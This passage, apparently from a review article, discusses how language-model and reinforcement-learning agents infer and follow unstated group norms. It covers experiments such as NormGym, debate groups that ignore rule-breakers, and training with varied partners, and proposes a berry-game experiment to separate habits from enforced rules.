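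Two features of the experiment make the general pattern look somewhat worse than it is. One is that a single compliant move usually carries little information. In the invented apple example, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian newcomer correctly raised its credence in the norm only from 5% to 9% after seeing somebody walk past an apple. Small changes after each compliant move would be reasonable if they added up, but in the case of the 173 moves they didn't.

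The other is the way the prompts present the evidence. When the newcomer is sanctioned, the prompt describes it in words, and the memory keeps up to five such events after they have dropped out of the ten-step record. When another agent is sanctioned, a red cross appears in the picture for one step. The memory template lists where the others stood but has no entry for sanctions against them, so these survive only if the model mentioned them in its own notes. The ten-step limit also matters in the 173-move case, because at about three such moves per step, the model had a record of roughly 30 at a time. Thirty should still have been plenty, but a newcomer with a full written log of everybody's moves and sanctions might learn noticeably more from others, which would be easy to test.

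### Can training fix it?

Li and colleagues tried to teach the missing skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They used 33 of the norms for training and kept 17 for testing, with a separate training run for each family. The test norms were very similar to the training norms. For example, a model trained on "no left door" and "no bottom door" was tested on "no right door".

The study compared four kinds of exercise. For each question, the model produced four answers, and training made an answer more likely if it scored above the average of the other three. The table shows, in per cent, how well the model learned each exercise and how well it did as a newcomer in the café with the 17 unseen norms.

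| Exercise | Accuracy on the exercise, before and after | Joint success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6, 47.0 | 3.9 | 33.3 |
| Choose an efficient, permitted move | 26.0, 55.7 | 2.0 | 43.1 |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4, 79.9 | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| Choose moves and judge others | 39.7, 70.2 | 13.7 | 44.1 |

The model got much better at every exercise, but little of this improvement carried over. The best result was 7 successes in 51 episodes (13.7%). Some of that improvement is unrelated to norms, because the trained model also reached its goals more often.

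The version trained only to judge scored zero, but it started from the untrained model, while the others first imitated successful episodes and so had some practice at playing. A model that can barely reach a door will score badly however good its judgement is. The fairer comparison is between the version trained only to choose moves, which had one success, and the version trained to choose moves and judge others, which had seven. Both started from the same point and ended with nearly the same task success. This suggests that learning to judge other agents' moves helps an agent choose its own, although a difference of six episodes could be luck.

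The training left the original weakness in place. Even after it, the model's guesses hardly changed when it watched others comply or get sanctioned.

### A debate that shuts out rule-breakers

The sanction in Wynn and colleagues' experiment is vaguer than in NormGym, where a newcomer knows when somebody has broken the rule. Two group members, both running GPT-5 nano, discuss hard multiple-choice questions with a newcomer running Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter model that can benefit from their help. The agents give an initial answer to each question, then discuss it for three rounds. If the newcomer's last message broke the norm, the members reply only "No response."

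The 48 norms concern how messages are written. Thirty-eight are ordinary instructions, such as including a light-bulb emoji, writing exactly three paragraphs or ending with a farewell. The other ten use invented words, such as "drendal" instead of "and". The group discusses 50 questions in a row. The newcomer at first only watches the members talk to each other, then gradually takes part more.

The simplest newcomer had only a memory of the last ten debates. It answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly and almost never followed the norm, even when it used a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet. Wynn and colleagues conclude that a newcomer needs a separate component for working out norms.

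A simpler possible explanation is that the newcomer's instructions never say the group might have a rule. They encourage it to debate, and to find constructive ways of restarting the conversation if others won't engage. A model that gets "No response." may reasonably interpret this as a technical fault or stubbornness.

### Telling a newcomer that there may be a norm

Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026), in *LoSoNA*, measured how much such a hint helps. In their test, a model reads a group chat whose participants follow an unstated norm, then writes the next message. In one chat, friends respond to bad news with a practical suggestion and never with sympathy. In another, people answer yes-or-no questions with a single word. Nobody breaks the norm or gets sanctioned, so the model has only compliant behaviour to learn from.

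With no hint, eight models followed the norm in an average of 33.2% of the 38 chats. When the prompt mentioned that a repeated local pattern or norm might matter, the average rose to 46.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which went from 36.8% to 84.2%, and Claude Fable 5, which went from 47.4% to 81.6%, accounted for most of the increase. GPT-5.5 hardly changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1 fell by 10.5 points.

The size of Gemini's gain calls for some caution. Winiarek and colleagues discarded every chat in which an earlier Gemini model already gave the right kind of answer without seeing the norm in use. This probably lowered Gemini's score without the hint, leaving it more room to improve. A Gemini model also judged all the answers.

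Still, at least two models can learn a norm from compliance alone, which seems to contradict NormGym. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 24.0% in the café, although NormGym's prompt also says that a norm may apply. Several differences could explain this. In the chat, the model sees the whole conversation as text, and the other participants demonstrate the kind of message it has to write. In the café, complying often means not doing something. To discover that the left door is forbidden, a model has to notice over many steps that nobody uses it, working only from pictures and lists of coordinates. The chat norms also resemble what real groups of friends do, so a model may have seen similar norms before.

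### Four ways of looking for the rule

Wynn and colleagues' own remedy is a "normative module", a second model that rewrites the newcomer's message before it goes out. They built four versions:

- *Direct Edit* sees transcripts of the members' conversations and edits the message to match them. It never states a rule.
- *Infer + Edit* first sums up the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit.
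- *Contrastive* compares the members' messages with those for which the newcomer was shut out, and looks for the difference.
- *Theory of Mind* keeps notes on what each member seems to believe the norm is and how strongly that member enforces it, then combines them with the newcomer's own guess.

Direct Edit, the simplest design, did best, with 61% of messages following the norm on average. Results also varied widely by model: averaged over the four designs, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters reached 69%, while Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 nano each reached about 35%. Infer + Edit was especially sensitive to the choice of model, with 63% for Gemma but 6% for Qwen. Its second step applies the rule inferred in the first, even when that rule is wrong.

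More elaborate reasoning about the members helped little. In a smaller test on six norms with the Qwen model, the agent with the Theory of Mind module followed the norm 20.0% of the time. Adding a guess about what the members thought of the newcomer raised this to 21.1% and increased the model calls per debate from five to seven.

Results also varied by type of norm. Norms that call for inserting a symbol or phrase were the easiest, averaging 61%, while norms that require using a word an exact number of times averaged 17%. Language models have difficulty counting their own words even when told the rule, so some of these failures probably come from difficulty in carrying out the norm. Other differences have no obvious explanation. The Qwen model with Direct Edit followed a rule to begin with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the same rule with "zorbax" less than 2%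 of the time.

Some of the modules' instructions also make certain norms harder to discover or follow. In the Contrastive module, the editor is instructed to produce plain text with no special characters, but about a third of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. In the Theory of Mind module, the model is instructed to ignore message length, which makes it hard to discover a norm of writing fewer than 30 words. Comparing the four designs therefore also involves comparing their prompts.

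### Copying habits that nobody enforces

In another test, Wynn and colleagues gave individual members quirks that no one enforced and counted how often the newcomer copied at least one quirk. Developmental psychologists call such copying over-imitation.

Newcomers that followed the norm better also over-imitated more, and many copied the quirks more often than they followed the norm. In one group the norm was to include a lightning bolt, while the quirks were a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module inferred that every message had to contain all four and made up a purpose for each, such as using the star for secondary points in a list. The two modules that look at sanctions, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, over-imitated somewhat less than the others.

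This is hardly a mistake for Direct Edit, because its instructions are to make the message consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, and the quirks are among those patterns. Infer + Edit receives only the members' successful conversations, so it has no refusals to learn from. It could still detect that both members use the lightning bolt and only one uses the star. This is harder for the Theory of Mind module, because it receives the members' messages in one batch without the speakers' names.

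Children also over-imitate, often because they take an odd action to be a norm, but preschoolers do it less when copying has a drawback. To test whether the models would also become more selective, Wynn and colleagues capped messages at 200 words and made the quirks take up many of them. One member might open with a fourteen-line sonnet, another with a series of alliterative sentences from A to Z. The newcomer and its module were both told the limit.

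The models copied the quirks anyway, which often left no room for the answer or the norm. Accuracy and norm-following dropped steeply for nearly all combinations of model and module. Both fell by more than half for Gemma 4, which had been the best.

A newcomer could distinguish the norm from the quirks by experiment. With four candidate markers, it could send four messages, each leaving out a different one. Three would go through, and the newcomer could identify the norm from the marker missing in the message that got "No response." It would go without the members' help for one round out of about 150. The modules never try this because they are built to satisfy every pattern they have found. A message with all four markers always works, so they don't learn which one was needed. Wynn and colleagues suggest designing future modules to check whether a message would have been sanctioned without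 a given feature.

### Why the two distractor tests disagree

NormGym includes a similar test with a much better result. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect record and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. These agents all left by the same door under the procedure norms and paused after every step under the access and allocation norms. GPT-5.6 Sol never named the habit as the norm, and it kept its perfect record on six of the eight norms. The other two both forbid a door. On one of them, it mistook the pauses for a system of queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

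Much of the disagreement probably arises because the two tests measure different things. Wynn and colleagues count copying directly, whereas joint success counts only violations of the true norm and unfinished tasks. A newcomer that paused after every step, as the others did, could therefore still score perfectly if it finished in time. In the tests of procedure norms, the newcomer had little chance to copy the habit because its instructions already named the door it had to leave by.

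The written guesses in NormGym look much more like the debate results. When Li and colleagues broke the models' final guesses into separate rules, 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules were neither stated nor implied by the norm, and another 29% repeated the task instructions. For a norm about how to queue, the model described the queue correctly but added a compulsory exit route and several forbidden areas. Claude Opus 5 still had the highest joint success, because extra caution rarely causes a violation. As with the Bayesian newcomers, the extra rules would do more harm if the model could also punish.

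The sanctions also differ in how much they reveal. A red cross appears over one agent at the moment of a particular move. A newcomer that doesn't pause sees no cross, which is direct evidence that pausing is optional. In the debate, "No response." applies to a whole message and doesn't indicate what was wrong with it. The members never break the norm, so the newcomer can learn only from its own failures.

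Finally, the models differed greatly in ability. NormGym's distractor test used one of the strongest models available, on norms chosen because it had already mastered them. The debate used a 4-billion-parameter newcomer and modules of modest size, on norms that many of them could barely follow. Even so, the habits in NormGym should have been harder to dismiss in one respect, because all the other agents shared them, whereas a quirk in the debate belonged to only one member.

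Running GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate would show how much of the difference is due to the model, and counting how often it paused in the café would show how much is due to the scoring.

### Groups that never change

The two experiments are not independent, because they share two co-authors, Gillian Hadfield and Seokhyun Baek, and use Hadfield's account of norms and normative competence. Both therefore assume that a group has one norm that all its members know and enforce in the same way. Winiarek and colleagues work at a different organisation, Humalike Research, but their chats are fixed transcripts, so the groups can't react to the newcomer.

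The established agents in NormGym follow scripts, and the debaters receive the norm in their instructions, so a newcomer can't change the norm they follow, however long it stays. In the groups of learning agents described in earlier sections, by contrast, a newcomer's violations and mistaken punishments could gradually change what the others did. Li and colleagues list changing norms and noisy sanctions among the things NormGym leaves out, and Wynn and colleagues mention groups with several newcomers or a still-forming order.

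None of these newcomers arrives with a norm from another group, either. They start with no guess, or with whatever a language model assumes about polite behaviour. An old norm would be easy to add to NormGym. After the 200 steps, the newcomer could keep its written guess and spend another 200 steps in a café with a different norm. GPT-5.6 Sol ignored 173 counterexamples to a rule it had made up, so it might hold on even longer to a rule that had kept it out of trouble in its last group.

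## Which training prepares agents for partners with other conventions?

The newcomers in NormGym had to work out a norm on arrival, using the abilities they had gained in earlier training. Designers who know that an agent will meet strangers can train it in advance by showing it a few records of the group it will join, letting it practise with many kinds of partner, teaching it to work out during play how its partner behaves, or rewarding it for coordinating in ways that suit most partners. Each of these methods has improved results with other agents, but none of the main experiments tested whether an agent obeys a rule that its new group enforces.

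### A few records of the group it will join

A carmaker can simulate traffic as often as it likes, but cars that learn together may all settle on the left and then enter a country that drives on the right. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, correct for this with a small set of recorded actions from the real group. Simulated agents fill all the roles and learn from reward as usual, but each also gets credit for assigning a high probability to what the real members did. Agent $i$ maximises

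$$\mathbb{E}[\text{return}_i]+\lambda\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D_i}\log\pi_i(a\mid s),$$

where $\mathcal D_i$ contains the recorded situations and actions for its role, and $\lambda$, set to 1, is the weight of the records. The reward teaches the agents how to drive, so the records only have to tip them towards one side of the road.

The two-letter game from earlier shows how little that can take. Suppose a match is worth 10 points, both players choose B with probability $p$, and each has a single record of a real player choosing B. The slope of a player's objective, as it changes its own probability of B, is

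$$10(2p-1)+\frac1p.$$

The $1/p$ term comes from the record. It makes the players drift towards B from any starting $p$ above 0.36, instead of only above 0.5. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, in certain two-player games, starting the agents off with recorded actions similarly enlarges the convention's basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points that lead to the group's convention. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), which builds on their work, gives the same explanation for the benefit of the records.

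In the example, players that start below 0.36 end up choosing B about 14% of the time, which isn't a stable outcome of the original game. Lerer and Peysakhovich warn that the records can create such false solutions. They suggest reducing $\lambda$ to zero during training, although a fixed $\lambda$ caused no apparent problems in their games.

In one traffic game, ten agents cross a grid, gaining 1 point for each destination they reach and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Twenty training runs produced two conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. Just 20 records, two for each agent, were enough for a newcomer to learn the convention of the nine agents it would join. Agents that copied the records without learning from reward drove badly.

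The second game has far more possible conventions. A speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go to that landmark. There are $20\times19\times18=6{,}840$ ways to give each landmark its own symbol. Copying was enough for the speaker, who only has to learn three symbols, but it failed badly for the listener, who also has to learn how to move. The listener did well with the combined method after relatively few records, presumably because it could practise with a simulated speaker that had learned the right symbols.

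In the third game, two agents can each pick plants worth 1 point, or step on a stag together for 5 points each. No run of ordinary self-play led to joint hunting, because hunting earns nothing while the partner is still bad at it. The researchers created hunters by changing the payoffs, then gave records of their play to agents training in the original game. These agents often learned to hunt, so training with records can teach agents a convention they would almost never find by themselves.

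The test partners in these games follow a convention incompatible with what self-play often produces, so the games directly test whether an agent can adapt to a different convention. But nobody punishes a newcomer for breaking the convention. The loss comes from the failed coordination itself, as when a car on the wrong side of the road crashes or a hunter catches nothing because its partner picks plants.

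The method would probably have trouble with an enforced silly rule. It assumes that the group's behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that no member can gain by deviating alone. A taboo on harmless red berries meets that condition only if people punish offenders, and an orderly group may have no punishment to record. If the records show only people walking past red berries, the simulated agents have a slight reason to avoid red berries in the recorded situations but no examples of punishment to copy. Reward would then encourage them to eat red berries. If the designers also reduced $\lambda$ to zero, the taboo could disappear before the newcomer leaves the simulation. The records would need to include some violations and what happened next, and the designers would need new records for every group.

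### Practising with many kinds of partner

When nobody knows which group the agent will join, it can instead train with varied partners. An influential early version of this approach, fictitious co-play, dates from 2021. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *PopGen*, where they use it as a baseline. The designer trains several self-play teams from different random starts, saves copies from the early, middle and final stages, and freezes them. A new agent then trains with all the copies. Four runs with three copies each make 12 partners, some competent and some clumsy. But an early copy usually has the same strategy as the later ones from its run and differs only in skill.

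*RPM* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) also has agents practise with their own past versions, but keeps many more of them. Its "ranked policy memory" sorts saved policies into bands by the return they earned in training. At the start of some episodes, the program picks a random band for each player, then a policy from that band. This keeps low-return policies from being picked too often just because many were saved. If 600 of 1,000 saved policies are in the lowest of 20 bands, drawing from all the policies at random would pick one of those 600 60% of the time, but drawing by band does so only 5% of the time.

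The researchers tested this on six Melting Pot games, using one scenario from each, with co-players kept out of training. They report an average gain of about 402% over the same learning algorithm without the memory. This figure needs some caution because a percentage gain can be huge when the baseline scores close to zero, and because they trained RPM only three times per game. The ablation better shows what the bands contribute. In Pure Coordination, agents scored 0.76 with well-chosen bands and 0.22 when the program ignored the bands. The corresponding scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma game were 10.56 and 9.78, but with the widest bands the score fell to 4.24. Qiu and colleagues say it takes several attempts to find the right width. Anyone who chooses it by looking at test scores is no longer testing with entirely unseen partners.

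One of the tests puts a single agent among seven hosts that always play "stag", where its best response is to play "stag" too. The visitor has to match the hosts' convention because it earns less if it plays "hare", but the hosts enforce no rule against playing "hare".

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) object in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* that RPM's fixed library leaves agents poorly prepared for teammates who often change strategy. Their method adjusts the agent's network during play according to how the others behave. Lerer and Peysakhovich had raised a more basic objection, that training one agent against a mixture of partners makes it more robust but doesn't solve the problem of incompatible conventions.

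### Partners written by a language model

PopGen uses a language model to create varied partners. The model writes many descriptions of how someone might play, such as a cook who specialises in carrying onions to the pot, and keeps the best ones. It then writes a program for each description. Using recordings of the program's play, it estimates how often the program matches its description, and a second model suggests corrections. The learning agent practises with four of these partners, more often with those it does badly with.

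Teiletche and colleagues tested agents with 16 partners they had scripted by hand, four for each of four two-agent games: meeting at one of four landmarks, collecting food, hunting prey and cooking soup. The table gives average team rewards, which are comparable only within a column.

| Training partners | Landmarks | Food | Prey | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final copies from self-play | 1.01 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 63 |
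| Fictitious co-play | 0.93 | 0.80 | 1.27 | 41 |
| MEP, rewarded for acting differently from one another | 1.45 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 34 |
| CoMeDi, trained to work badly with earlier partners | 1.56 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 86 |
| PopGen | 1.70 | 0.87 | 1.59 | 121 |

PopGen has the highest average in every column, and its agents did best with 14 of the 16 partners. But its result in the soup game depends heavily on one partner, a cook who loads and starts the pot but never serves. PopGen's agents earned 341 with that cook and 36 to 53 with the other three. Without that cook, their average would be 47, against 88 for agents trained with CoMeDi. The results also varied so much between the five runs that the two methods' error bars overlap.

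A second experiment supports the idea that variety among practice partners matters. The researchers kept the amount of training in the soup game fixed and changed only the number of distinct behaviours among the eight practice partners. With one or two distinct behaviours, every agent failed completely with at least one test partner. With three or more, the worst result improved markedly.

Random variation between training runs doesn't reliably provide such variety. In the landmark game, sets of four self-play runs covered an average of 2.8 of the four landmarks, about as many as four random choices would (2.7). In one set, the agents from all four runs chose the western landmark, so an agent trained with them would hardly ever have practised going anywhere else.

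PopGen's test partners differ in their roles and habits. A cook who only carries onions doesn't object if someone else carries them too, although the soup may not get served. The landmark game comes closer to testing conflicting conventions, because one partner always heads for the farthest landmark, but the agent can see where its partner is going and follow. Neither can punish the other, even if the agent guesses wrong.

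### Working out the partner during play

An agent that remembers what has happened in an episode can change its behaviour even when its weights are frozen. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied how to train this ability in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Their agents spend half their training episodes with another learning agent and half with a randomly generated strategy, without being told whom they are playing. Each strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

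An agent does better by cooperating with any of these random strategies that is much more likely to cooperate if the agent has just cooperated, and by defecting against any that is about equally likely to cooperate whatever the agent does. It therefore has to infer its partner's strategy from the first few rounds and adjust, and the researchers confirmed that trained agents do this within an episode.

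It is less obvious why this should make two selfish learners cooperate. The explanation starts with the possibility that another player can exploit an agent that adapts. In the usual textbook payoffs, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose one player cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. The partner's best response is to cooperate every round, which gets it an average of 1.8 points per round instead of 1, while the first player gets 3.8. This is called extortion because the partner does better by giving in but gets a poor share.

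Weis and colleagues reproduced these steps separately. They froze an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. They then trained two extortioners together. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, first within episodes and then through weight updates, and both became more cooperative.

Agents that trained without the mixed pool, only with another learner, ended up in mutual defection. They had no reason to learn to adapt, so the other player couldn't influence their behavior. Agents that trained with the mixed pool but were told who their partner was also ended up defecting, because they could choose a response without testing the partner. These two comparisons are good evidence that having to infer the partner's strategy matters. The first comparison is slightly weaker for one of the two learning methods, because it also removed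 that method's initial training on games between random strategies.

Here the unfamiliar partners have different strategies, and some retaliate against defectors. But they respond only to how the agent has treated them. No group classifies actions as right or wrong, and no third party punishes anyone. An agent trained this way might well learn to obey a strictly enforced rule, but it would probably have to break the rule first, and it would have an incentive to stop obeying if the punishment stopped. Hosts could also exploit its readiness to adapt to get better terms in every bargain.

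### Rewarding good coordination in general

A designer could also try to reward what successful coordination has in common across partners. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for these common principles in a game where a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. Each starts with 50 points and loses some by speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross gains 50. In a collision, the pedestrian ends up with −150 points and the vehicle with −100.

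From 3,456 games between 96 people, the researchers derived three principles. The players should make it clear early who will go first. One should claim priority while the other yields. The player with the advantage, such as a higher speed or a shorter distance to go, should usually go first.

They put these principles into prompts for language models and trained small, fast networks to imitate one model's decisions. In live games with 24 new participants, the two players' combined score was almost four times as high with the network based on the principles as with the network based on a plain prompt, and 43% above the average for two humans.

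For the reinforcement learning check, Yang and colleagues trained two agents with the same network and the same pool of opponents. The first agent's reward, $r^{\text{base}}$, covers its progress, its expected score and the risk of collision. The second agent's reward is

$$r_t=r^{\text{base}}_t+0.010\,\frac{\Delta W_t}{100}-0.010\max(0,E_t-5.27)-0.020\,\frac{|S_t-90|}{90}.$$

$\Delta W_t$ is the change in the two players' expected combined score, and $E_t$ is the accumulated uncertainty about the outcome. An angle measures how far each player's behaviour favours the other, from 0° (completely selfish) to 90° (completely altruistic), and $S_t$ is the sum of the two angles. A sum near 90° means one player is claiming priority and the other is giving way. No separate term represents who has the advantage.

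By the end of training, the estimated collision probability was about 0.05 for the second agent and 0.15 for the first. The angles added up to about 90° for the second agent and 75° for the first agent, which tended to be too aggressive. In a tournament among ten policies, the second agent had the highest average score, and its games had the highest combined scores.

The weights inside $r^{\text{base}}$ also differ between the two agents, so these results don't isolate the effect of the principles. The second agent's penalty for collision risk is twice as large, 0.030 instead of 0.015. At a collision probability of 0.15, this adds about 0.0023 to the penalty at each step, while the new angle term adds 0.0033 when the angles total 75°. Some of the improvement may come from penalising collision risk more heavily.

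The tournament is also weak evidence of how the agents play with strangers, because most of the policies in it were networks that imitate people or language models, and both agents had trained with those kinds of opponent. The live games are better evidence, but they tested the network based on a language model, not the reinforcement learning agents.

The researchers call their principles social norms, but the players can punish each other only by risking a crash that hurts both. The participants differed in how they played, but the study didn't compare groups with different crossing customs. The principles may also favor some customs over others. The language model's prompt encourages the vehicle to be somewhat more assertive because it loses less in a collision. Where drivers are expected to stop for pedestrians, that advice would lead it to break the local rule.

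### Why variety need not teach an agent to obey

Training with varied partners usually maximises the agent's average reward across the pool. This leads to obedience only if obeying raises that average, and even then the agent may not learn to recognise a rule. In Köster and colleagues' berry game, for example, suppose each host group bans one harmless colour and, as in the earlier example, a banned berry earns the agent 4 points but loses it 28 on average through punishment. Suppose also that the agent has no memory with which to tell the groups apart.

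If an agent trains with four groups that each ban a different colour, each of those colours is banned a quarter of the time. Eating food of one of these colours earns 4 points but brings a 28-point penalty when that colour is banned, so it is worth $4-28/4=-3$ points on average. The agent therefore learns to avoid all four colours everywhere. It follows every training group's rule, but it will break the rule of a fifth group that bans another colour.

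Now suppose the pool contains 23 groups, each banning a different harmless colour of berry. Eating any of these berries is worth $4-28/23\approx2.8$ points on average, so the agent learns to eat them all and accept the occasional punishment. Training with more groups has therefore taught it to break the rule of every group it meets.

An agent with memory can do better by avoiding the banned colour after its first punishment. It would come across about four berries of that colour per episode, and could avoid most of the roughly 112 points it would otherwise lose. So a varied pool can reward an agent for detecting rules if the pool's groups enforce different ones and the agent can remember what happened. Partners that differ only in how they move or cook don't offer this practice.

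Learning to punish is even harder. Unless the game rewards punishment, as the berry game does, an agent that maximises its own reward could learn to obey every local rule without ever helping to enforce one.

### An experiment that would separate the two

None of the five main studies varied partners' habits separately from the rules they enforced. The berry game could be adapted to do this. Researchers would train host groups that differ in how they move and forage, and teach each group to ban one harmless colour. They would then train newcomers for the same number of steps with one of three sets of hosts: hosts with varied habits but the same ban, hosts with similar habits but varied bans, or hosts that vary in both. Each newcomer would need a memory, and its weights would stay frozen during the test.

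The test would combine familiar and unfamiliar habits with familiar and unfamiliar bans:

| | Familiar ban | New ban |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar habits | Checks that training worked | Tests adaptation to a rule |
| New habits | Tests adaptation to habits | Tests both together |

The new bans must concern colours that no training group had banned. Otherwise, a newcomer could pass by avoiding everything that was ever forbidden.

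Two further host groups would help researchers interpret the results. One would have no ban and eat berries of that colour freely, to show how often newcomers eat them when no rule forbids it. The other would avoid those berries without punishing anyone, to show whether newcomers follow an enforced rule or just copy what they see. Researchers would count violations before and after the newcomer first sees a punishment. They would need many episodes because a newcomer finds only about four berries of any one colour in each.

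To test enforcement, researchers would count how many offenders and how many innocent hosts the newcomer punishes. Offenders couldn't carry a mark that the newcomer knows from training, since that would identify them. Each test should run once with and once without the 15-point gain for punishing, to show whether newcomers enforce the rule only when rewarded for it.

If practice with partners of varied habits raises a newcomer's reward among unfamiliar hosts but leaves it eating the newly banned colour as often as before, the newcomer has learned to cope with different players but not different rules. Newcomers that practise under varied bans have learned something more general about rules if that practice makes them stop eating the new colour soon after the first punishment. Li and colleagues tested part of this by fine-tuning on NormGym with some norms held back, but those norms closely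 resembled the training ones and the newcomer couldn't punish. Norm-adaptive policies would make a useful comparison, since they can switch only among norms their designers have listed.
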